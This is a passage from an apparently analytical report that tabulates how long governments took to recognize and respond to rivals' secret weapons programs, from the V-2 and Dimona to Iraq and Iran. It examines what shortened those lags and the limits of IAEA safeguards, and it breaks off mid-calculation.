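The protest led Soviet officials to improve their denials. In July a group met in Moscow to draft the foreign minister's reply, which said the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Western experts first visited the laboratories in January 1991 and came away more suspicious. In September 1992 Russia certified that offensive research had stopped and promised to halve the number of people in military biology and cut its funding by 30 percent, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The certification came nearly three years after Pasechnik's defection and twelve and a half years after the DIA's judgment.

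Libya's case looks slow because the agencies held off until October 2003 to protect their sources inside the Khan network.

The table gives the lags, calculated from the dates above.

| Case | Recognition | Decision | Effect on the ground | Recognition to decision | Recognition to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African test site | August 1977 | August 1977 | Site abandoned by end of August 1977 | Under a month | Under a month |
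| Indian tests | 11 May 1998 | 13 May 1998 | Sanctions, 13 May 1998 | 2 days | 2 days |
| North Korean test | 9–16 October 2006 | 14 October 2006 | UN sanctions; enforcement varied by country | −2 to 5 days | Unclear |
| Missiles in Cuba | 15 October 1962 | 20 October 1962 | Quarantine, 24 October 1962 | 5 days | 9 days |
| V-2 | 18–29 June 1943 | 29 June 1943 | Raid, 17 August 1943 | 0 to 11 days | 7 to 9 weeks |
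| Sputnik, first US satellite | 4 October 1957 | 8 November 1957 | Launch, 31 January 1958 | 5 weeks | 4 months |
| Sputnik, NASA | 4 October 1957 | 29 July 1958 | Agency opened, 1 October 1958 | 10 months | 12 months |
| Soviet atomic test, hydrogen bomb | 19–20 September 1949 | 31 January 1950 | First full-scale device, 1 November 1952 | Over 4 months | Over 3 years |
| Al Kibar | Spring 2007 | By 6 September 2007 | Israeli strike, 6 September 2007 | At most 5½ months | 2½ to 5½ months |
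| Pakistan, Kahuta | November 1978 to January 1979 | By 6 April 1979 | Aid suspended; plant continued | At most 5 months | 11 weeks to 5 months |
| Libya | April 2000 to July 2002 | October 2003 | Cargo seized, October 2003 | 1 to 3½ years | 1 to 3½ years |
| Soviet biological weapons, full scale | October 1989 to May 1990 | May 1990 (protest) | Russian cuts promised, September 1992 | At most 7 months | 2 to 3 years |
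| Iran, Natanz | By late 2002 | 23 December 2006 | UN sanctions; plant continued | At least 4 years | At least 4 years |
| North Korean reactor | April 1984 | 21 October 1994 | Reactor frozen, 1994 | 10½ years | 10½ years |
| Dimona | December 1960 | No sanction | Visits from May 1961; work continued | Never | Never |

### Why recognition did not lead to action

Henry Sokolski led a two-year project on the role of intelligence in counterproliferation policy, with more than 50 current and former officials, intelligence officers and academics. They compared eight cases: the nuclear programs of India, Pakistan, Israel, Taiwan, South Korea and Libya, and rocket programs in Argentina and South Africa. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski 2018) concluded that a lack of effective action was "rarely due to a lack of timely intelligence".

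He gives two main reasons for inaction. Officials often had goals they valued more, as the United States did with Pakistan during the Afghan war. In other cases, including India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea once their programs were fully under way, they concluded that they had no good way to stop the work. Intelligence officers seldom pressed officials to act, partly to stay out of policy and partly to protect their sources. Froscher reports that officials also saw few good options on North Korea in the late 1980s, and that one later admitted to a reluctance to face the issue.

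The opposing argument is that good options existed earlier but were gone by the time of the discovery. According to a Wilson Center essay, early detection "expands the range of counter-proliferation options". Cohen and Burr think that if the United States had found Dimona a year or two sooner, pressure on its suppliers, France and Norway, might have ended the project. That is plausible because Israel already had the heavy water and much of the building by December 1960. But the French president himself tried to withdraw France from the project in 1960, and Israel persuaded France to let its companies finish their contracts, so American pressure would have had to achieve more than his did.

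Much of the disagreement is over the word "timely". Sokolski asks whether officials knew enough when they chose not to act, and for Israel and Pakistan they did, whereas Cohen and Burr ask whether knowing earlier would have given officials a better choice. Sokolski himself advises governments to take modest steps before a problem becomes "too hard", which implies that timing matters. His sample cannot show how often ignorance prevents action, because it includes no programs that outsiders missed for most of their existence, such as Iraq's electromagnetic separators. He acknowledges that intelligence agencies missed the early construction of Syria's reactor.

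Taiwan and South Korea are the best evidence that early warning helps. Both sought nuclear weapons in the mid-1970s, the United States learned of it early, and American pressure stopped both. Sokolski credits American domestic politics. He says the State Department was still embarrassed that India had used American heavy water to make its first bomb, and a law Congress passed in 1978 made the White House quick to act against South Korea. The law can't fully explain the outcome, since American pressure had already led South Korea to drop its purchase of a French plutonium plant in early 1976. Both countries also depended on the United States for their defense, which gave American threats unusual force.

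Early action can also lead a government to hide its program. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it began operating. Iraq began secret enrichment work soon afterwards, and foreign governments took about nine years to recognize it.

### Urgency, options and plans

If urgency set the pace, governments would act fastest when a rival was about to succeed. Three cases roughly fit this, though in each the response came a little after the warning time had run out. Kennedy ordered the quarantine about two days after the first launchers in Cuba could fire. Israel bombed Al Kibar about a month after the earliest date the reactor could have started. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran eight months after Natanz first enriched uranium.

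Yet the fastest sanctions came after tests, when it was too late to stop the rival from succeeding. The US and Soviet governments also responded more to public demonstrations than to accurate secret assessments. US analysts had forecast a Soviet satellite for almost two years before Sputnik, but Eisenhower chose not to race to launch one first. Soviet officials had known of the Anglo-American bomb project since 1942, but Stalin ordered an all-out program only on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

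The available options explain less about why governments acted than they seem to, because an option is usually judged good on the grounds that the government took it. A fairer test is whether the rival already depended on the responding government. Taiwan and South Korea depended on the United States, and they stopped their nuclear weapons programs. Israel and Pakistan also received American aid, but the United States decided that the drawbacks of using it as leverage were too great. Officials who said they had no option often meant that they disliked the options they had.

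The best predictor of how quickly a government responded is whether it already had a plan. Governments with a plan acted within weeks or a few months, as with the blockade force, the army's satellite rocket, the expansion of bomb production and the 1994 sanctions law. Responses that officials had to invent, such as NSC-68 and NASA, took most of a year. But governments did not always want to use their plans. The Symington Amendment had been law for more than two years when analysts recognized Kahuta, and the officials who had to apply it spent that winter looking for reasons to wait.

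## Whether the lags cluster

Governments took anywhere from hours to more than a decade to recognize the programs described so far. Most of the apparent clustering by type of program disappears when every lag is measured from the same kind of date, although one difference remains. Without that adjustment, the lags are days for tests, months to years for large sites, years for enrichment plants, and a decade or more for biological weapons. If that pattern had held, a program's footprint would predict how much time its rivals have to respond.

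### Sorting the programs

The programs are grouped here by what each had to build or do before it worked. Some had to explode or launch something. Others needed a large site, a uranium enrichment plant, or a biological laboratory. The rest are small secrets, such as a codebreaking method or a torpedo. Grouping programs by how outsiders found them would bias the test. Those found by defectors, for example, would have long lags almost by definition, since cameras or sensors would usually have caught a more visible program before anyone defected.

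Under this rule, the Anglo-American atomic bomb counts as a large site because it needed some of the largest plants ever built, even though Moscow learned of it from stolen documents. South Africa's program counts as enrichment because it depended on enriched uranium, even though a satellite exposed it by photographing a test site.

In 1978 Argentina began building a secret enrichment plant near Pilcaniyeu, and about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project, according to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021). Argentina's president announced the plant in November 1983, and it first enriched uranium in 1986. In November 1985 the CIA claimed to have known about the plant since 1981, though its earlier assessments had not mentioned it. A former Argentine official said that the US embassy's nuclear attaché had asked to inspect the site because of satellite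 images, and that his hosts had camouflaged everything for the visit. The United States therefore recognized the plant sometime between 1981 and November 1983.

### The combined table

The table is original to this report, because a search found no published list of such lags. Recognition means recognition by the US government, except for the V-2 and Libya (Britain), the atomic bomb and public-key cryptography (the Soviet Union), and Enigma (Germany). A dash marks a date or lag that is missing or does not apply. Lags are in years (y), months (mo), weeks (wk) and days (d).

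| Kind | Case | Program start | Capability date | Recognition | First response | Start-to-recognition lag | Capability-to-recognition lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Soviet nuclear test | — | 29 Aug 1949 | 19–20 Sep 1949 | 19 Oct 1949 | — | +21 to 22 d | 29 to 30 d |
| Test | Sputnik | — | 4 Oct 1957 | Same day | 8 Nov 1957 | — | Hours | 35 d |
| Test | Chinese nuclear test | — | 16 Oct 1964 | Same day | — | — | Hours | — |
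| Test | Indian test of 1974 | — | 18 May 1974 | Same day | — | — | Hours | — |
| Test | Indian tests of 1998 | — | 11 May 1998 | Same day | 13 May 1998 | — | Hours | 2 d |
| Test | North Korean test | — | 9 Oct 2006 | 9–16 Oct 2006 | 14 Oct 2006 | — | Minutes to 7 d | −2 to 5 d |
| Test | Chinese hypersonic test | — | 27 Jul 2021 | Probably by 20 Sep 2021 | — | — | At most 8 wk | — |
| Large site | V-2 | Spring 1936 | 3 Oct 1942 | 18–29 Jun 1943 | 29 Jun 1943 | About 7 y | +8 to 9 mo | 0 to 11 d |
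| Large site | Anglo-American atomic bomb | Aug 1941 | Jul 1945 | Mar–Oct 1942 | Late 1942 to early 1943 | 6 to 13 mo | −2 y 9 mo to −3 y 4 mo | At most 1 y |
| Large site | Dimona | Oct 1957 | Late 1963 | 2–8 Dec 1960 | None | 3 y 2 mo | About −3 y | Never |
| Large site | Missiles in Cuba | Late May 1962 | 18–28 Oct 1962 | 15 Oct 1962 | 20 Oct 1962 | Nearly 5 mo | −3 to −13 d | 5 d |
| Large site | Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1979 | Never ran | Jul 1983 | — | About 4 y | Negative | — |
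| Large site | Yongbyon reactor | 1979–80 | Aug 1985 to early 1986 | Apr 1984 | Dec 1985 or Oct 1994 | 3 to 5 y | −1 y 4 mo to −1 y 9 mo | 1 y 8 mo or 10½ y |
| Large site | Al Kibar | 2001 | Aug 2007 at the earliest | Spring 2007 | 6 Sep 2007 | 5 to 6½ y | −3 to −5 mo | 2½ to 5½ mo |
| Enrichment | South Africa | 1974 | Nov 1979 | Aug 1977 to Jul 1978 | Aug 1977 | 2 y 8 mo to 4 y 6 mo | −1 y 4 mo to −2 y 3 mo | Under 1 mo |
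| Enrichment | Pakistan | Dec 1975 to Jul 1976 | Apr 1978 | Nov 1978 to Jan 1979 | 6 Apr 1979 | 2 y 4 mo to 3 y 1 mo | +7 to 9 mo | 11 wk to 5 mo |
| Enrichment | Argentina | 1978 | 1986 | 1981 to Nov 1983 | — | 2 to 6 y | −2 to −6 y | — |
| Enrichment | Iraq | About 1982 | By early 1990 | Jun–Jul 1991 | — | About 9 y | At least +1 y | — |
| Enrichment | Iran, whole program | 1987 | 1999–2002 | By late 2002 | Oct 2003 or Dec 2006 | At most 15 y | At most +3 y | 14 mo or over 4 y |
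| Enrichment | Libya | 1995–97 | Never | Apr 2000 to Jul 2002 | Oct 2003 | 2 to 7 y | Negative | 1 to 3½ y |
| Enrichment | North Korea, whole program | Late 1990s to 2000 | Unknown | By Oct 2002 | — | 2 to 5 y | Unknown | — |
| Single plant | Iran, Natanz | About 2000 | Apr 2006 | By late 2002 | As for Iran | At most 3 y | −3 y or earlier | As for Iran |
| Single plant | Iran, Fordow | 2006–07 | Dec 2011 | Early to mid-2009 | — | 1 to 3 y | −2 to −3 y | — |
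| Single plant | North Korea, Yongbyon hall | Apr 2009 | By Nov 2010 | By Nov 2010 | — | At most 1 y 7 mo | Unknown | — |
| Biological | Soviet Union, first illegal site | 1973 | Before 1973 | Mar 1980 | May 1990 | 6 y 2 mo to 7 y 2 mo | Positive | About 10 y |
| Biological | Soviet Union, scale of the program | 1973 | By 1990 | Oct 1989 to May 1990 | May 1990 | 15 y 9 mo to 17 y 4 mo | Near zero | At most 7 mo |
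| Biological | South Africa, Project Coast | Apr–May 1981 | By Mar 1990 | Sep 1991 | — | 10 y 4 to 5 mo | At least +1 y 5 mo | — |
| Biological | Iraq | About 1985 | About 1989 | By Jan 1991 | — | At most 6 y | At most +2 y | — |
| Small secret | Type 93 torpedo | 1926–28 | 1933 | Apr 1943 | — | 14 to 17 y | +9 to 10 y | — |
| Small secret | Breaking of Enigma | By 1932 | Dec 1932 | Not before May 1945 | None | Over 12 y | At least +12 y 5 mo | — |
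| Small secret | Zero fighter | Oct 1937 | Apr 1939 | Dec 1941 to early 1942 | — | Just over 4 y | Just under +3 y | — |
| Small secret | Public-key cryptography | By Jan 1970 | 1973 | Unknown | — | Unknown | Unknown | — |

### Medians by kind

The lags run from hours to about 17 years, a ratio of more than 100,000 to one. On an ordinary scale the longest lags would swamp the rest, so a logarithmic scale, which compares lags by ratio, makes more sense. On that scale, the midpoint between 5 months and 7 years is √(5 × 84), or about 20 months, instead of 44. The capability-to-recognition lags stay on an ordinary scale because some are negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm.

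Many lags are intervals, so most medians below have two figures: the median if every lag was as short as the dates allow, and the median if every lag was as long as they allow. Iran's enrichment program and Iraq's biological program have only upper limits, so their shortest possible lag is zero. The medians leave out public-key cryptography and the three single plants, which belong to programs already counted. They use March 1980 for the Soviet biological program because the coding rules take the start of the range.

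| Kind | Programs | Start-to-recognition, median | Start-to-recognition, range | Capability-to-recognition, median | Response lag, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and launches | 7 | — | — | Hours | 8 to 12 d (4 cases) |
| Large sites | 7 | 3 y 2 mo to 4 y | 5 mo to 7 y | −3 mo to −1 y 9 mo | 3 wk to 8 mo (6 cases) |
| Enrichment | 7 | 2 to 6 y | 2 to 9 y, Iran up to 15 y | Sign uncertain | 6 to 15 mo (4 cases) |
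| Biological | 3 | 6 y 2 mo to 7 y 2 mo | 6 y or less to 10 y 5 mo | Positive | About 10 y (1 case) |
| Small secrets | 3 | 12 to 17 y | 4 to 17 y or more | +9 to 10 y | — |

In the hypothesis, the lags for tests are short because they are counted from the explosion or launch, while the lags for the other kinds are counted from the program's start. India formally restarted work on nuclear devices in 1972, according to Bollfrass, and the United States learned that it was building one only from the test in May 1974, about one and a half to two and a half years later. The Soviet bomb program started in late 1942 or early 1943, and US analysts were estimating its completion date by October 1946, so that lag was at most about four years. When counted from the program's start, two of the fastest-looking cases therefore have lags similar to those for reactors and enrichment plants.

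The median lags for large sites and enrichment plants also overlap almost completely, even though centrifuges leave a much smaller footprint than reactors. The main reason may be that enrichment programs had to import parts, while Dimona and Al Kibar stood in deserts where few outsiders looked.

The response lags depend only loosely on the kind of program. Even among large sites, they range from a few days for the V-2 and Cuba to no response for Dimona.

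### Which groupings survive

With so few cases, one program or one disputed date could produce a pattern, but none of the following changes separates the two groups. Leaving out each program in turn gives a large-site median of 3 to 4½ years and an enrichment median of 2 to 6½. Moving South Africa and Argentina into the large sites gives 3 to 4½ years for that group and 2 to 7 for enrichment. Counting single plants in Iran and North Korea instead of the whole programs gives 2 to 4 years for enrichment. If American analysts recognized Dimona in 1958, as one retired CIA photo analyst claimed, the large-site median is still 3 to 4 years.

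The claim that biological programs take a decade or more to recognize depends on the Soviet case, and three programs are too few to settle it. If recognition means the US military's judgment about Sverdlovsk in March 1980, the median lag is six to seven years. If it means understanding the scale of the program, the median is about ten and a half years, but it falls to eight or less when the Soviet Union is left out.

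The remaining difference is between programs that had to build a reactor, base, radar or enrichment plant and those that did not. The 14 programs that had to build one were recognized a median of two and a half to five years after they started. For the other six, three biological programs and three small secrets, the median was eight to nine years. If any single program is left out, the first group's median stays between two and five years and the second's between six and ten. Using the later Soviet date raises the second group's median to 11 to 13 years.

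The difference is clearer in whether recognition came before the program succeeded. Of the 12 programs in the first group with a known sign, foreign governments recognized nine before they worked. In the second group, all five with a known sign worked first. If the sign had nothing to do with the kind of program, the chance of all nine early recognitions landing in the first group would be

C(12,9) / C(17,9) = 220 / 24,310, or about 1 in 110

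where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the cases are not a random sample and the division into two groups came after looking at the data. Half of the second group also dates from before 1945, when no country had satellites and, in these three cases, the observers were at peace with the secret's owner for part of the time or had shut their minds to the possibility.

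### Cases that ended before anyone noticed

Germany never recognized the breaking of Enigma, and dropping such a censored case discards the fact that the secret lasted more than 12 years. Treating the surrender as the moment of recognition makes the lag too short. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a patient leaves a trial alive, and they handle it with a survival curve:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

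S(t) is the estimated share of programs still hidden after t years. Each bracket stands for one recognition date up to t. In it, n is the number of programs still hidden and under observation just before that date, and d is the number recognized on that date. A censored case counts in n until its record stops, then drops out without lowering the curve. The example uses the six programs that needed no large plant, with lags rounded to whole years and Iraq's lag set at its upper limit.

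| Years since program start | Still hidden just before | Event | Share still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | Zero recognized | 83 percent |
| 6 | 5 | Iraq's biological program recognized | 67 percent |
| 7 | 4 | Soviet biological program recognized | 50 percent |
| 10 | 3 | Project Coast recognized | 33 percent |
| 12 | 2 | Enigma's record ends | 33 percent |
| 14 to 17 | 1 | Type 93 recognized | 0 percent |

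Just after year 12, the curve puts the share still hidden at 33 percent. That share would be 20 percent without Enigma, or 17 percent if Germany had recognized the break in 1945. The fall to zero at the end means little, because by then the estimate depends on a single torpedo.

The method assumes that the reason a record stops is unrelated to how well the secret was kept. That is doubtful here, because the record stops at the end of the war, which the Allies' reading of Enigma messages helped bring about. A survival curve can also include only programs that are known to have existed. Enigma can be included because Allied veterans eventually told the story.

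### What the table leaves out

The data omit programs that nobody has found, which makes the recent lags look short. A program that began in 2015 can appear in a table compiled in 2026 only if someone found it within 11 years, whereas there has been almost a century to find one from 1930. Fordow and the Yongbyon hall have two of the shortest lags among the enrichment plants. Better surveillance may explain this, but programs from the same years that take longer to find would not yet be in the data.

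The same problem affects claims about how well inspections work. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure by the IAEA in countries that accept its strictest rules, which let inspectors visit undeclared sites. But a successful evasion would not be a known failure. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries under those rules for undeclared nuclear activity.

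Baker also cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. The table omits the last two, as well as Taiwan. Programs that ended early, like Taiwan's and South Korea's, leave fewer documents and attract fewer historians, so the table is probably missing short lags.

Famous failures, on the other hand, are easy to find. Bollfrass notes in Good Authority that legislative inquiries and news investigations look into errors and seldom into correct estimates. The emphasis on failures makes the table's medians too long, while the missing programs make them too short, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

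Closed files make every recognition date less certain. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, notes that the most important judgments are often classified and that officials rarely state their uncertainty explicitly. Open testimony can also mislead. In April 1991 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency's nuclear division told a congressional committee that American knowledge of Iraq's nuclear program was "good at the strategic level", according to the Wilson Center. Within three months, inspectors uncovered an enrichment program that American analysts had missed for nine years.

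This comparison excludes false alarms, because a program that does not exist has no lag. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that aluminum tubes Iraq was buying matched earlier Iraqi centrifuge designs. The Wilson Center's papers show that specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were for rockets. An agency that raised the alarm at every suspicious purchase would have short lags but make many errors like this one.

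### High accuracy and long lags

Bollfrass found that American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time. This is compatible with lags of several years because most countries have no secret weapons program most of the time. Suppose analysts assess ten countries every year for 20 years. One country starts a secret program halfway through, and they take five years to recognize it. They make five errors in 200 assessments, so they are right 97.5 percent of the time despite the five-year lag.

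A forecast can also be accurate and unhelpful. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* treats this as literally correct, because India tested a device five years and four months later. Another 1969 report predicted at least six months' warning of an Indian test, except for a simple demonstration. India's test was arguably a simple demonstration, and London had no warning of it. Bollfrass found that West German intelligence reported on India with so little analysis that it had few chances to be wrong.

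Scholars disagree about whether the errors are mostly overestimates or underestimates. Bollfrass found mostly underestimates, but earlier work, including a study of US misestimation by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, found mostly overestimates. In *Weapons grade*, a profile of Montgomery, Koch describes his view that the failure to find Iraqi weapons in 2003 fit a decades-old habit of overestimating nuclear threats, which could lead to rash decisions. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper with nearly the same title as Montgomery and Mount's study, reports in its abstract that the United States overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated others'.

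Some of the disagreement may come from mixing forecasts with judgments about the present. In the Indian and Argentine cases, Bollfrass found that analysts usually described current capabilities accurately but struggled to predict what governments would do next. They were most likely to overestimate a country when they thought it was in an arms race. Only errors about the present lengthen a detection lag, and an exaggerated forecast does little to shorten one. In October 1964, days after China's first test, US analysts thought India could make about a dozen weapons by 1970. India had none by then, and US intelligence agencies gave no warning before it exploded a device in 1974.

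## What shortened the lags

The kind of program only partly explains why some governments recognized a rival's work within months and others took a decade. Six other factors recur in the cases: sensors already in place, human sources, purchase records, inspections, repeated photographs of the same ground, and an analyst who doubted the accepted estimate. The table pairs cases that differ mainly in one of these factors, using the dates from earlier sections. The difference in lag within each pair also has a rival explanation.

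| Possible cause | Case with it | Case without it | Lag counted from | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors in place | North Korean test of 2006: minutes | Indian tests of 13 May 1998: no detection abroad | The explosion | Detection against none |
| Repeated photographs | Yongbyon reactor: 3 to 5 years | Al Kibar: 5 to 6½ years | Program start | 0 to 3½ years |
| Human source | Soviet knowledge of the Enigma break: at most 11 years | German knowledge: over 12 years 5 months | First break, December 1932 | At least 1 year 5 months |
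| Purchase records | Pakistan: 2 years 4 months to 3 years 1 month | Iraq's electromagnetic program: about 9 years | Program start | About 6 to 7 years |
| A doubter with influence | V-2: about 6 months | Type 93 torpedo: 3 years | First detailed reports | About 2½ years |
| Inspectors with wide powers | Iraq after the Gulf War: 3 to 5 months | Iraq before the war: about 9 years | End of the war; program start | Over 8 years |

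### Sensors and photographs

India's two explosions of 13 May 1998 and North Korea's test of 2006 were all underground and below a kiloton, but seismologists abroad recorded only the North Korean one. In the years between, the organization set up under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was building a worldwide network of about 300 stations. Baker notes that the network has detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The network may explain the difference, but it is also possible that India's explosions were smaller or that the ground absorbed more of their energy, in which case newer sensors might also have missed them.

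Sensors that could find a program before it succeeds would matter more, but they work well against only some kinds of plant. The National Research Council describes a 1999 IAEA study of a hypothetical network of 26 air-sampling stations in the Middle East. The study covered only areas with the roads, power lines and towns that a secret plant would need. In 85 percent of that area, the stations would have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting a release from a plant extracting plutonium. For a centrifuge plant, they would have that chance in only 2 percent of the area. A plant making 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year might lose only 0.01 to 1 gram of it to the air. The air-sampling flights of 1949 avoided this problem because a bomb exploded in the open air releases its fallout into the atmosphere.

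Yongbyon and Al Kibar are the best pair for testing whether photographs shortened the lag, because the two reactors had nearly the same design. US satellites photographed Yongbyon, in North Korea, during construction, and according to the National Research Council, steam rising from its cooling tower in 1986 confirmed that it was running. For Al Kibar, in Syria, analysts had only a few useful older images of a finished shell, and the United States got a few months of warning instead of well over a year.

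Syria also disguised its reactor, while North Korea built its own in plain view at a known research center. More frequent pictures might have revealed the Syrian reactor before the outer walls went up, but concealment may explain as much of the difference in lag as coverage does. Cuba gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of coverage, because the missiles, the island and the analysts would have been the same without the restrictions on U-2 flights. Flying on the old schedule would have shortened the lag by two to four weeks.

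Analysts apparently did not spot the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon in repeated photographs. They could recognize a reactor from its shape, but a hall of centrifuges looked like any other industrial building.

### Insiders

The Soviet Union knew by 1943 that the Allies were reading Enigma, because John Cairncross passed it decrypted messages. Germany had no source inside Bletchley Park, and its experts rejected the warning from Switzerland. The quality of the evidence may explain the difference, since a decrypted message proves that someone has read it, whereas the Swiss report was only a claim. The German experts, unlike the Soviets, were also judging a system they had approved themselves.

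The more people who know a secret, the more chances there are for one of them to reveal it. If N people know, and each has a chance p of telling a foreign government in any year, the chance that the secret lasts t years is

(1 − p)^(N × t)

Suppose p is one in a thousand. The National Research Council cites 300 people as the most that South Africa's weapons program employed at one time. A group that size would have about a 5 percent chance of keeping the secret for ten years. The dozen people who knew the whole of Argentina's enrichment project would have about an 89 percent chance. The formula assumes that people act independently and that the foreign government believes them. Real values of p are unknown and probably vary a great deal, since some states screen their staff carefully and punish disloyalty severely.

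The council suggested raising p deliberately. Countries would pass laws making it a crime to take part in banned nuclear work, require witnesses to report it to an international commission, and guarantee them immunity. A government planning to cheat could try to weed out likely informants but could never be sure it had succeeded. These measures would help most in detecting production, because a complete secret program needs at least several hundred people, while a few can guard a hidden store.

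Without such a scheme, informants come forward when it suits them. Vladimir Pasechnik left the Soviet Union about 16 years after it relaunched its biological program. His defection ended the uncertainty over the program's scale, but no foreign government could have planned on it.

### Purchases and the size of a program

Pakistan's orders for inverters led Britain and the United States to its centrifuge plant within about three years. Iraq's electromagnetic separators stayed hidden for about nine, until inspectors found them with a defector's help. The contrast is weaker evidence for tracking purchases than it looks. Analysts were also watching Pakistan closely after India's 1974 test, whereas they considered electromagnetic separation obsolete and were not looking for it. Washington also favored Iraq in its war with Iran during the 1980s, which may have made officials less curious.

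Alex Bollfrass found that estimates were typically less accurate for import-heavy programs, which also counts against purchases as a source. He notes in Good Authority that British and American intelligence watched A. Q. Khan while he was importing parts for Pakistan and still underestimated the country's progress.

These two results are compatible because the comparison of Pakistan with Iraq measures how long analysts took to recognize that a program existed, while Bollfrass measured whether their estimates were right throughout a program's life. An unusual import order can reveal what a country wants, but imports also let the country move faster than its own engineers could, so an analyst who judges it by its engineers will underestimate its progress.

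He also found that analysts assessed large, complex programs less accurately than small ones, and that collecting more information did not seem to make up for this. They were also more likely to misjudge countries that produced nuclear power. This is surprising because a large program leaves more physical evidence. According to the National Research Council, producing material for about ten bombs a year takes 40 to 80 tonnes of natural uranium, and a reactor making that much plutonium would give off as much heat as a small city.

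A large program is probably easier to notice but harder to interpret. A country with power stations has an innocent reason to train nuclear engineers, buy uranium and build laboratories, which makes a secret purpose harder to see. The council similarly wrote that a weapons program is harder to detect if it is part of a large civil one.

Information helps little if nobody analyzes it, as West German reports on Argentina show. West Germany sold Argentina its first power reactor and exchanged nuclear staff with it. Yet *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* describes a West German assessment from about 1974 that contained no information on which international controls applied to Argentina's nuclear fuel. None applied to the plants that made material usable in a bomb. In July 1985, another West German report on Argentina's nuclear work left out the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant, which the Argentine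 president had announced 20 months earlier.

### The analyst who disagreed

British and American experts each misjudged a new weapon because they thought they knew how it had to work. In Britain, R. V. Jones disagreed with the experts who expected a giant solid-fueled rocket, and he had access to the photographs and to the ministers. Britain recognized the V-2 about six months after agents' reports began to arrive. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance dismissed Henri Smith-Hutton's report on the Type 93 torpedo, and nobody with Jones's standing took it up. The US recognized the torpedo three years later.

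The rival explanation is that Britain had better access. It was at war and could send aircraft over Peenemünde, while in 1940 the United States was at peace with Japan and could not photograph the inside of its destroyers. But lack of access doesn't explain the 16-month delay after Pearl Harbor, when American crews were already meeting the torpedo in battle. Jones's judgment also had little effect until someone ordered new photographs. He had believed the anonymous letter from Oslo in November 1939, but Britain took another three years and seven months to recognize the rocket.

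John McCone's doubts about Cuba had more effect than another official's would have, because he ran the CIA and could press for full U-2 flights to resume.

Histories of intelligence give more attention to doubters who turned out to be right than to those who were wrong. Matthew Meselson was careful and independent, but for about a decade he doubted the CIA's correct judgment that the Sverdlovsk anthrax came from the military compound. Always siding with the dissenter would have shortened some lags and lengthened others.

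### Why the older inspections missed secret sites

Iraq hid its electromagnetic uranium enrichment program for nine years while under IAEA inspection, with some of the work in buildings next to declared facilities. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered the program within months, partly because a defector helped them and partly because defeat had left Iraq less able to refuse them. The UN's biological inspectors also had wide powers, but they took until early 1995 to conclude that Iraq had used imported growth medium for weapons.

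Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard arrangement since the early 1970s, a state declares all its nuclear material. The IAEA checks the accounts by counting and weighing containers, taking samples and installing cameras. For the most sensitive material, it takes enough samples to have a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion. Its benchmark is a "significant quantity", meaning 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, although critics say a bomb could need far less.

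Safeguards at declared facilities have a strong record. Baker found no attempt by any state to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these agreements. States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all did so while under comprehensive safeguards, and the IAEA did not notice. It also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and nuclear purchases by South Korea. The main exception was North Korea, where the first inspections found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared.

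Baker gathers four explanations for why the negotiators left this gap. They expected national intelligence agencies to find secret sites and report them. They thought most countries could not build a complete chain of nuclear plants on their own. They considered far-reaching inspections politically unacceptable, and they had no good method for finding hidden plants. The first assumption failed in Iraq, and the others became less true over time. Baker cites few sources for these explanations because the specialists who offer them mostly give little evidence.

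### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq, the IAEA began using powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples and asking for plant designs earlier. It also drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states began to adopt in the late 1990s. It made three main changes:

- States must declare more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on the same site as a nuclear facility.
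- Inspectors can visit those places with 24 hours' notice.
- Inspectors can ask to take environmental samples at any other location in the country. A state that can't give access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them nearby or by other means.

The power to take samples is useful because nuclear work leaves particles behind. Inspectors wipe a surface with filter paper, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the dust. This can show whether someone has enriched uranium and to what level, or when a plant separated plutonium. The National Research Council considered it highly likely that sampling at a suspect site would reveal any significant enrichment or reprocessing there.

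Inspectors still need to know which site to visit. According to Baker, the IAEA finds suspect locations mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and has no comparable method of its own. The Additional Protocol allows sampling over wide areas, but Schoeppner notes that this requires approval from the IAEA's Board of Governors. The protocol therefore shortens the time between suspecting a site and knowing what it is, but does less to help inspectors find suspect sites in the first place. It also binds only the states that adopt it.

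No major failure is known to have occurred under the two agreements together, but few states are known to have tested them. Baker's one case of a state pursuing nuclear weapons under an Additional Protocol is Iran, which denies seeking them. Inspectors took samples at three suspect sites, at least some of which other governments had pointed out, and found particles of processed uranium at all three. So the system detected the activity, but Baker could not establish how long detection took.

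A short calculation shows how little such a record proves. If a system misses a share m of violations, the chance that it catches all of n attempts is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest value of m that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a perfect record is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

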